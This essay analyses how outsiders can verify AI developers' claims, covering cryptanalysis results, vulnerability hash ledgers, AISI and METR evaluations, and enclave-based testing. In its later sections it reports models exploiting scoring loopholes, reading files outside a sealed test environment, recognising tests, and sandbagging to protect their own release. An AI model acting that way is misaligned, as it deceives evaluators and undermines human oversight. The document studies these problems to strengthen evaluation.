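The clearest example so far is Anthropic's attack on HAWK, published on 28 July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review at NIST, the American standards agency, which was considering it as a future standard.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that attackers could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found this way. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found one. The attack roughly halves the effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided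 as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as safe as its designers had thought, which would reduce the efficiency that was its main attraction.

Anthropic released code that carries out the whole attack on the small version in a few hours, so anyone can run it to check whether it recovers keys. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June. On 29 July they confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process (The Hacker News, 2026). Earlier that day the same outlet had found no independent reproduction of the key recovery, and Anthropic's announcement did not make clear whether the designers had run the code or only reviewed the proof. Their withdrawal is still very convincing, because they had the most to lose and therefore every reason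 to look for a mistake.

It confirms the attack but not Anthropic's account of how the attack was developed. Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, and that the human operator was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. A team of specialists working for a year could have produced the same code.

Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check because nobody can run it. Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Anthropic puts the speed-up at 200 to 800 times, but Green isn't sure how real it is. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and about 2⁸⁹ operations, far too many to carry out in practice. The model took a week to devise the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to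 convince themselves that it was right. They are much more confident about a later attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, because it runs in under an hour on a desktop computer and they can test whether it recovers a randomly chosen key.

Anthropic also published the model's written reasoning from the session in which it came up with the main idea for the AES attack. This is some evidence that the model did the work, and more than most announcements include, but Anthropic chose the session and supplied the text.

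### What a hash proves

Outsiders can't check a result while the developer has to keep it secret. The hashes that Anthropic published in April for unrepaired software flaws partly solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and the file could even be empty. But once the company releases the matching document, the earlier hash rules out the possibility that it waited for somebody else to report the flaw and then claimed to have already known about it.

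In May Anthropic opened a much larger ledger of hashes. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hashed document, including the project, the code version, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a second hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. The list has no field for which model found the flaw, what people told it, how many attempts failed or what the search cost. Adding these would be useful because Anthropic would have to commit to its account before knowing which findings would attract attention. The hash would still prove only that Anthropic had written down these details by the time it published the hash, not that they were true.

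Someone can also misuse hashes by committing to a hundred different predictions and revealing only the one that comes true. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking the ones it withdraws, so outsiders can count the documents it hasn't revealed. The commitment date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so an outsider who wants proof of timing needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

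Anthropic has opened few of these documents so far. The ledger that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November contains 7,349 hashes, and at least 98 of the findings behind them (1.3 per cent) are now public with an official identifier. Some delay is normal. According to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing, the industry usually waits 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing it.

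Anthropic was responsible for some of the delay. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, identified ten findings in June that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Anthropic then did not update the ledger until late August, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

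The table shows the November figures next to those from the ledger's first weeks. The earlier figures come from Garrity and from a post on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a security project.

| | May to early June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Revealed in the ledger | 27 | at least 98 |

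The number of patches is the most useful figure for a sceptic, because maintainers seldom repair flaws that don't exist. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because the November counts combine its findings with those of other Claude models. Garrity also noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's report, which suggests that someone else had found those flaws first.

The dashboard partly answers Schneier's question about false alarms. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 per cent. But Anthropic hired the firms. It also gives priority to the flaws that look most severe and has had only about a sixth of the candidates reviewed, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The model's severity ratings are less reliable at the top of the scale. The firms agreed exactly with 88 per cent of 1,868 ratings, but with only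 170 of the 302 critical ratings, or 56 per cent.

### The dispute over the software flaws

The most heated argument is about a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found the flaw and built a working attack with no human help after the first request. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the flaw was not new. MIT had fixed the same shared code in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed version a year later and never applied the patch. On this view, the fix was in the model's training data, and the model may have recalled it.

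A flaw can be unknown in FreeBSD but well known in a close relative, so a model that finds it may have seen it in training. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check, but the possibility weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Carlini and colleagues had reasoned that a model that finds a previously unknown flaw must have made a genuine discovery, because the flaw cannot have been in its training data. The result still matters because FreeBSD had carried the flaw for 17 years, and a tool that finds missing patches would be as useful to an attacker as one that reasons from scratch. Mythos Preview also had to build an attack, which a patch doesn't provide, and split it across six network requests because it was too long for one.

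Critics also argue that cheap models can find the same flaws. flyingpenguin reports that the security company AISLE tried eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) and that all eight, including one priced at 11 cents per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD flaw. The more code the models had to search, the more impressive this result is.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview do an open search. It gave the model a whole project, had it rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and set separate copies to work through them with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. A tester can instead show a model the flawed code and ask what is wrong with it, which is a far easier task. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model always flags the flawed one but also flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It scores 100 per cent if the tester shows it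 only the flawed function, but in an open search it raises about 500 false alarms for one real flaw. A tester can expose this weakness by including sound code, such as the repaired version of the same function.

Some of the critics' evidence is stronger. Niels Provos, who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, found the flaw again using two public Claude models and an open-weight one, directed by his own software. Anyone repeating a published discovery already knows which program to search and when to stop, but Provos also found new flaws, where he had no such advantage. He concluded that finding flaws depends more on how someone organises the search than on having the most advanced model.

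Anthropic had already conceded part of this in April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, then on public sale, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but was much weaker than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks. The critics have shown that Mythos Preview is not the only model that can find such flaws, but this does little to weaken Anthropic's claim about attacks.

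Published attacks alone can't verify a claim that a model worked without human guidance, because a finished attack doesn't show how much guidance went into it. According to flyingpenguin, the security firm Calif.io built a working FreeBSD attack with Opus 4.6 in about four hours. Carlini and colleagues mention an outside company's success with Opus 4.6, presumably this one, and say that it needed human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview did not.

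The security researcher Kevin Beaumont passed on a simpler complaint, that Anthropic spent $20,000 to find an OpenBSD flaw that only crashes the machine. He is right about the crash, but the money also paid for several dozen other findings. Some of the critics' counts were misleading too. flyingpenguin compared 75 fixes with all 23,019 candidates, although Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of them to anyone who could fix them. Live in the Future emphasized that VulnCheck could trace just one official vulnerability record to Glasswing, but by November findings in the ledger had 230 such records.

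According to the same article, curl's creator called the findings "primarily marketing". His criticism is harder to dismiss because he was one of the maintainers whose praise for AI bug reports in general had helped persuade Willison that the danger was real.

### What Anthropic's partners found

The organisations in Project Glasswing could use the model. In May TechRadar reported that Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in under two months, and that Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs. Outsiders can check few of these, since many are in the partners' own systems. Critics also suspected that the partners' success came more from massive computing power and well-organised workflows than from the model's reasoning.

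The partners have interests of their own. flyingpenguin points out that Google, Nvidia and Cisco are investors in Anthropic, that JPMorgan was reportedly in talks to help Anthropic sell shares to the public, and that some partners benefit from alarm about AI because they sell security products.

These interests don't all favour exaggeration, because a company gains little by announcing that its own software has many security flaws. In June, Cisco even published a report unhelpful to Anthropic. It had run six advanced models across 1.8 billion lines of code, and flyingpenguin reads the results as showing that success does not depend on Mythos. If that reading is right, the report deserves more weight than a favourable one would, given Cisco's investment.

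### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders much less to check in their joint statement of 5 December 2026 than Anthropic had with HAWK. The companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and published no code, proof or hash.

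Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, but would not name them. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency. The companies connected the discovery to their own work by saying in their statement that the American government's warning of 2 December referred to their findings.

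This is good evidence that a weakness exists, because the centre has the expertise to judge and no model to sell. However, Martin's report does not make clear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or accepted the American assessment. Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies describe separate ones. He did not confirm what the models had contributed, and the companies' statement doesn't explain it.

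Their behaviour is some further evidence. Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. That would be expensive to do just to support a false claim. The British centre, by contrast, has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

The companies could have offered more evidence without publishing the method. Publishing a hash of each company's write-up would let outsiders confirm later what that company had known by 5 December. If the attacks are practical enough to run, an independent cryptographer could also generate a new key and challenge the companies to break it. The cryptographer would learn which algorithm was weak, so the companies would have to choose someone they trusted to keep it secret.

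## Outside tests of withheld models

A few outside organisations have tested Anthropic's Mythos models. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well Mythos Preview attacks computers, and the research organisation METR has examined whether successive Mythos models could automate AI research. Both had better evidence than the published flaws provide, but neither had enough time or attempts to test the strongest claims about these models.

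### The British hacking tests

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute reports testing the model on two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The score is an average over five runs of up to 50 million tokens.

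These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many steps. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

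The network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told it to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test supports Anthropic's general claim that the model is unusually good at hacking, but it didn't check more specific claims, such as the number of successful attacks on Firefox.

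Mythos Preview failed to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provides very little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment and doesn't show that power stations are safe from it.

### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30 per cent, but with a very wide margin. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* independent attempts is:

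[*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the top, three or fewer would be equally rare.

Whether this imprecision matters depends on the claim. A single complete run proves that the model can do the task. Someone worried about attackers doesn't need much more precision either, because even at a 7 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries ten times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are nearly useless for checking a stated success rate. If Anthropic had announced a rate of either 10 or 60 per cent, the institute's result would have been compatible with it.

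The institute later ran the same network with a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This was double the earlier success rate, but ten attempts with each checkpoint were too few to establish that the model had improved. The interval for six in ten runs from 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps heavily with the first. Fisher's exact test compares the two results more directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time. The institute would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

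The average number of steps completed is a better measure when attempts are few, because it distinguishes a run that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2. The institute's chart shows each model's lowest, highest and average results. Outsiders could do their own comparison if they had the step count from every run.

Failures are harder still to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Ten straight failures still allow a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at a one-sided 95 per cent confidence level:

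1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So a model that "cannot" complete the network might succeed one time in four. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, which would take about 30 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so the tokens alone would cost at least $240,000 before discounts.

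Any such ceiling also depends on the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the institute's networks by up to 59 per cent, according to OpenAI's guide for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). If a score is still rising, OpenAI recommends that testers describe it as performance under the budget used, not as a ceiling. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a run costs $800 and 30 per cent of runs succeed, each success costs about $2,700 on average, which would be more informative to an attacker than the success rate.

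### Two models with the same name

The change of checkpoint also caused confusion outside the institute. In the spring of 2026, some critics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose partly because testers had used different models under the same name. Some had run an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while others had run the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners in April. The critics weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early checkpoint.

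Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The April version scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, so judging by the index alone, the April version's lead over GPT-5.5 could be fairly small. Epoch AI took the scores from other people's reports, including the developers', rather than running the tests itself. It could not confirm further details about a benchmark belonging to XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview.

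The index mostly measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. The best models already scored near the top of Epoch AI's benchmarks for finding new flaws, so it looked at partners' experiences instead. The most useful account came from curl, whose code people and AI scanners had already searched thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one real flaw in it, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

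One in five is far below the 94 per cent that Anthropic's hired reviewers confirmed. Even with so few reports, the 95 per cent interval only reaches 72 per cent. The gap could arise because the two figures come from very different code. Curl's maintainers thought the number of false alarms was low. Suppose a model raises four false alarms in every large project it reads. In a project with 60 undiscovered flaws, 94 per cent of its reports could be right, but in a project with only one, 20 per cent could be. A fair test of false alarms therefore needs software whose approximate number of flaws the tester already knows.

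### METR and the limits of research ability

METR checked Anthropic's claim that Mythos models cannot replace its researchers, which is harder than checking what a model can do. It first examined Mythos Preview. According to *METR*, an online digest of the findings, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The task would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. Five insights from one task are too few to rank the models with confidence (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.52), but METR also found that Mythos Preview drew overconfident conclusions and tested its own ideas poorly, which a score would not have shown.

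METR has since published summaries on three more models.

| Model and date of summary | METR's access | What Anthropic supplied | METR's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | API | A small amount of information about the model's capabilities | 38 of its hardest software tasks and an open-ended research task |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | API with visible reasoning, for 10 business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee | Three: one on training a model quickly, one on open-ended research, one on conceptual arguments |
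| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | API | Answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher | Included the same test of training a model quickly |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on tasks chosen to give a quick upper bound on its ability, but the model did too well for them to provide one. It solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. But METR said a more confident judgment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

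METR compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The early and April versions of Preview differed so much in hacking ability that outperforming the early one doesn't show how much better Mythos 5 was than the model Anthropic's partners were already using.

To assess Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic. It had ten business days, half of what the European code of practice recommends for most evaluations, and ran only three tests of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces the findings. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It fell short of experts on the other two tests, which called for more judgment. METR concluded that the model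 probably could speed up researchers noticeably but not reliably run a project of several weeks without them.

This is a sensible reading of the results, but outsiders can't check all of it. The point in question is the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR gained confidence about that limit from another source, which it was not free to disclose.

Anthropic's summary of the system card accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low. But METR stated in a footnote, which Anthropic printed, that it did not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any of the company's thresholds. Readers of the summary alone could think METR had checked this.

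Checking it would be difficult in any case. Anthropic has stopped running its older automated research tests for this purpose, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. As with Mythos Preview, it relies mainly on its staff's daily experience of the model. It also has a newer test, CoBench, in which a model gets an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and has to diagnose faults that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Rerunning CoBench requires access to Anthropic's private files, which a certifier could get by working inside the company, as cascad works inside CASD.

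The summary on Mythos 5.2 again leaves it unclear whether METR tested the same model that Anthropic released. METR (2026) gives its observations as of 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and says its later work calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR believed this snapshot was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It also thought the snapshot was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. If Anthropic kept training the model after September, the released version may be stronger.

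### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the autumn METR got much deeper access and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Anthropic had acknowledged in a public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the report's private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. The public description was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close to two the figure was.

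METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

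METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. This matters because Anthropic counts only acceleration that it can attribute to AI, and it must be sustained. If the 80 per cent applies to the increase above the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives 2.4, so even eleven weeks inside the company did not settle whether the figure was above or below two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. His suspicion is reasonable, but METR's numbers don't prove it.

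In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It could hardly have reached that conclusion from ten days of API access, because the relevant evidence was in Anthropic's records, not in the model's answers.

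METR still depended on Anthropic, which supplied most of the data, as Meta did for its election studies. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the data came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be weak evidence about messier work.

### Failures with more than one explanation

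A filter that blocks prompts or diverts them to a weaker model, as Fable 5's did, can make a failed test worthless as evidence that the model lacks an ability. If the developer does not disclose the filter, or does not mark the answers it affected, the tester will record the failure as the model's even though the model never received the prompt.

A hidden filter can greatly change a model's score. If a model solves 60 per cent of tasks and the filter spoils half of its attempts, the tester sees a success rate of 30 per cent. Someone comparing this with an unfiltered run would think the model itself had improved greatly. Developers also change their filters. In a correction to the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic explained that some of the concerns it described applied to a "prior version of these safeguards". Two testers who ran the same tasks a month apart could have got different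 results from identical weights.

The obvious remedy is to switch the filters off for evaluators, and Anthropic does give some outside testers versions without harmlessness training. Testers then have to trust that nothing else is limiting the model's performance. In its report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the company assurances on which its conclusions rested, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Listing the assurances doesn't verify them, but a company that has signed a specific statement has more to lose if it turns out to be false.

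Evaluators can also test for filters themselves by mixing in tasks that look dangerous but are so easy that the model must be able to do them. If it fails those, something is interfering. This check would miss a filter that blocked only difficult tasks, so evaluators should also ask the developer for a log of every blocked or redirected request. OpenAI recommends reporting the number of samples spoiled by refusals.

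Scores can be too high as well. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People who read through the runs found that the model had sometimes exploited a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. During outside tests of Mythos 5.1, a partner caught the model using a flaw in its sealed environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a model that can read files outside the test might find the answers there. A total score would not reveal this, so the evaluator needs the transcripts and enough time to read them.

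### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested might do worse on purpose, for instance because a high score could keep it from being released. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. Repeating the test will not expose it, because 299 deliberate failures look the same as 299 failures caused by a lack of ability.

There is good evidence that models recognise tests and that this changes how they behave. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which the model noted that it might be in a test raised the share of runs with covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Another study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, altered the internal activity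 of several openly available models and found that awareness of a test changed their safety behaviour significantly, but differently from model to model, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

Mythos models often recognise tests without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites an analysis by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview silently recognised a test in 6.5 per cent of cases and acknowledged it in writing in 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's figure of 29 per cent for the same model presumably comes from a broader measure. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10, and counted those in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something it chose to do. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share was 43 per cent, up from 35 for Mythos 5.1. cheema also complains, with good reason, that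 Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Almost all of this concerns models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. A model that behaves better when it is being tested may still do its best on a hacking puzzle. Apollo Research tested directly for sandbagging by letting GPT-5.5 learn that high scores might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered nearly every question correctly, even though 52 per cent of the samples showed signs that it suspected a test. But *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR in its reasoning and sandbagged to protect its own release.

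Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. But Anthropic also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This weakens one of METR's safeguards, because METR could read the model's reasoning but not its internal activity.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access, which would let them read a model's internal activity. They could also suppress the part of that activity that represents being in a test and rerun the same tasks. If the scores went up, the model had probably been holding back. If they went down, the suppression might just have damaged the model. Anthropic has done such experiments on its own models. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders get the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need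 it.

Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its argument is still strong for claims about the limits of a model's abilities, because a hidden ability would make them false, but much weaker for claims that a model can do something. The British institute didn't need to know whether Mythos Preview treated the task as a possible test, because sandbagging can't explain how the model took over a network.

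### Who may edit the results

METR opens its summaries on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 with a note on independence. According to the first note (METR, 2026), the agreement was unpaid, METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could then "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the final version. The disclosure is clear, though readers can't see what Anthropic changed. METR would presumably have refused to sign anything false, but a company can make a summary more favorable without making it false, by softening an adjective or removing a doubt.

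The terms for the autumn assessment were better. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot check the calculations, but they know where evidence is missing, which an edited summary would not show them.

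METR took no money for this work either, though Anthropic let it use its models for free to analyze data. Not being paid removes one reason to favor the developer, but an evaluator can still want to be invited back.

The British institute published its results on its own website. Its post on Mythos Preview doesn't mention whether Anthropic saw or changed the text beforehand. The institute could easily have added a sentence on this, and METR's note would be a good model for it.

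OpenAI's playbook is of little use here. OpenAI sensibly asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing and to report the tools, budget, number of attempts and checks for cheating. But its list of what a report should contain omits who paid, who chose the evaluator and who could change the text, so a report could satisfy the whole list even if the developer had removed the worst result. OpenAI also suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as an example of a common set of tools for comparing coding models. Using the same tools for every model is good practice, but a company's models may well work best with that company's tools, so a neutral evaluator should try at least one other set.

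Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat independence as a central problem. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A company should be able to correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries is broader than a right to correct errors. The group includes people from METR and Apollo Research, which would do some of this auditing, and acknowledges that auditors still need to be paid in a way that makes them less dependent on the companies they audit.

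Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. An AAL-1 audit, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly concerns a particular system. An AAL-2 audit uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and also looks at the company as a whole. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 fit AAL-1, and its eleven weeks at Anthropic come fairly close to AAL-2. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and recommend that the leading companies start trying out methods that would make them possible.

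## Pilots of hardware that keeps both the model and the test secret

METR tested the Mythos models through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic's computers received every question METR asked. An evaluator in this position can make the developer promise not to store the questions, but can't check whether the developer keeps its promise. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model's score on them means little. The developer could give the evaluator the weights instead, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received an advanced model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret. Since 2024, a few organisations have tried running tests on computers with encrypted memory, so that neither side can read what the other puts in.

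### What each side has to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the *mutual privacy* problem. Let *P*ₘ be everything the model's owner wants to hide and *R*ₑ everything the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ₑ be everything the evaluator wants to hide and *R*ₘ everything the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when both pairs overlap:

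*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need to run a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer keeps private, and the developer's staff may need the questions to run the test.

Developers also keep secret the model's architecture, their training methods and the details of their safety measures. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer may prefer to be vague about which version of the model it has supplied, because it could then show evaluators one version and sell customers another.

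Evaluators keep their questions secret partly because a test of knowledge about weapons or hacking may itself contain dangerous information, and partly because they want to reuse the questions. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on their "semi-private" questions, because using the fully private ones would have meant sending them through OpenAI's API.

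A small leak can raise a score a lot. If a model can honestly solve a share *p* of the questions and has memorised the answers to a share *f*, it will score:

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *p*

A model that can solve 40 per cent of the questions and has memorised a quarter of them will score 55 per cent. For a ceiling claim, the danger is that the score will be too low, because a developer that had seen the questions could train the model to fail or refuse those particular ones. The evaluator would then conclude that the model lacked the ability.

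Leaks of public tests seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of 31 models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances", so the proportion is less certain. Developers have long offered contracts and promises not to log an evaluator's questions. These may well deter deliberate copying, but they can't stop an engineer from accidentally including a folder of test questions in a training run.

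### How attestation works

A hardware enclave is a protected mode of a processor. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the chip, so the people who run the computer should see only scrambled data, even if they remove the memory and examine it.

Encryption doesn't keep an evaluator's questions secret if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer. The evaluator therefore uses *attestation* to check exactly which software is running.

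It starts with *measurement*. As the computer starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the application. A common method is to keep a running value *h* and update it at each step:

*h*(new) = hash(*h*(old) followed by hash(next layer))

If anyone alters a single character in any layer, the final value changes.

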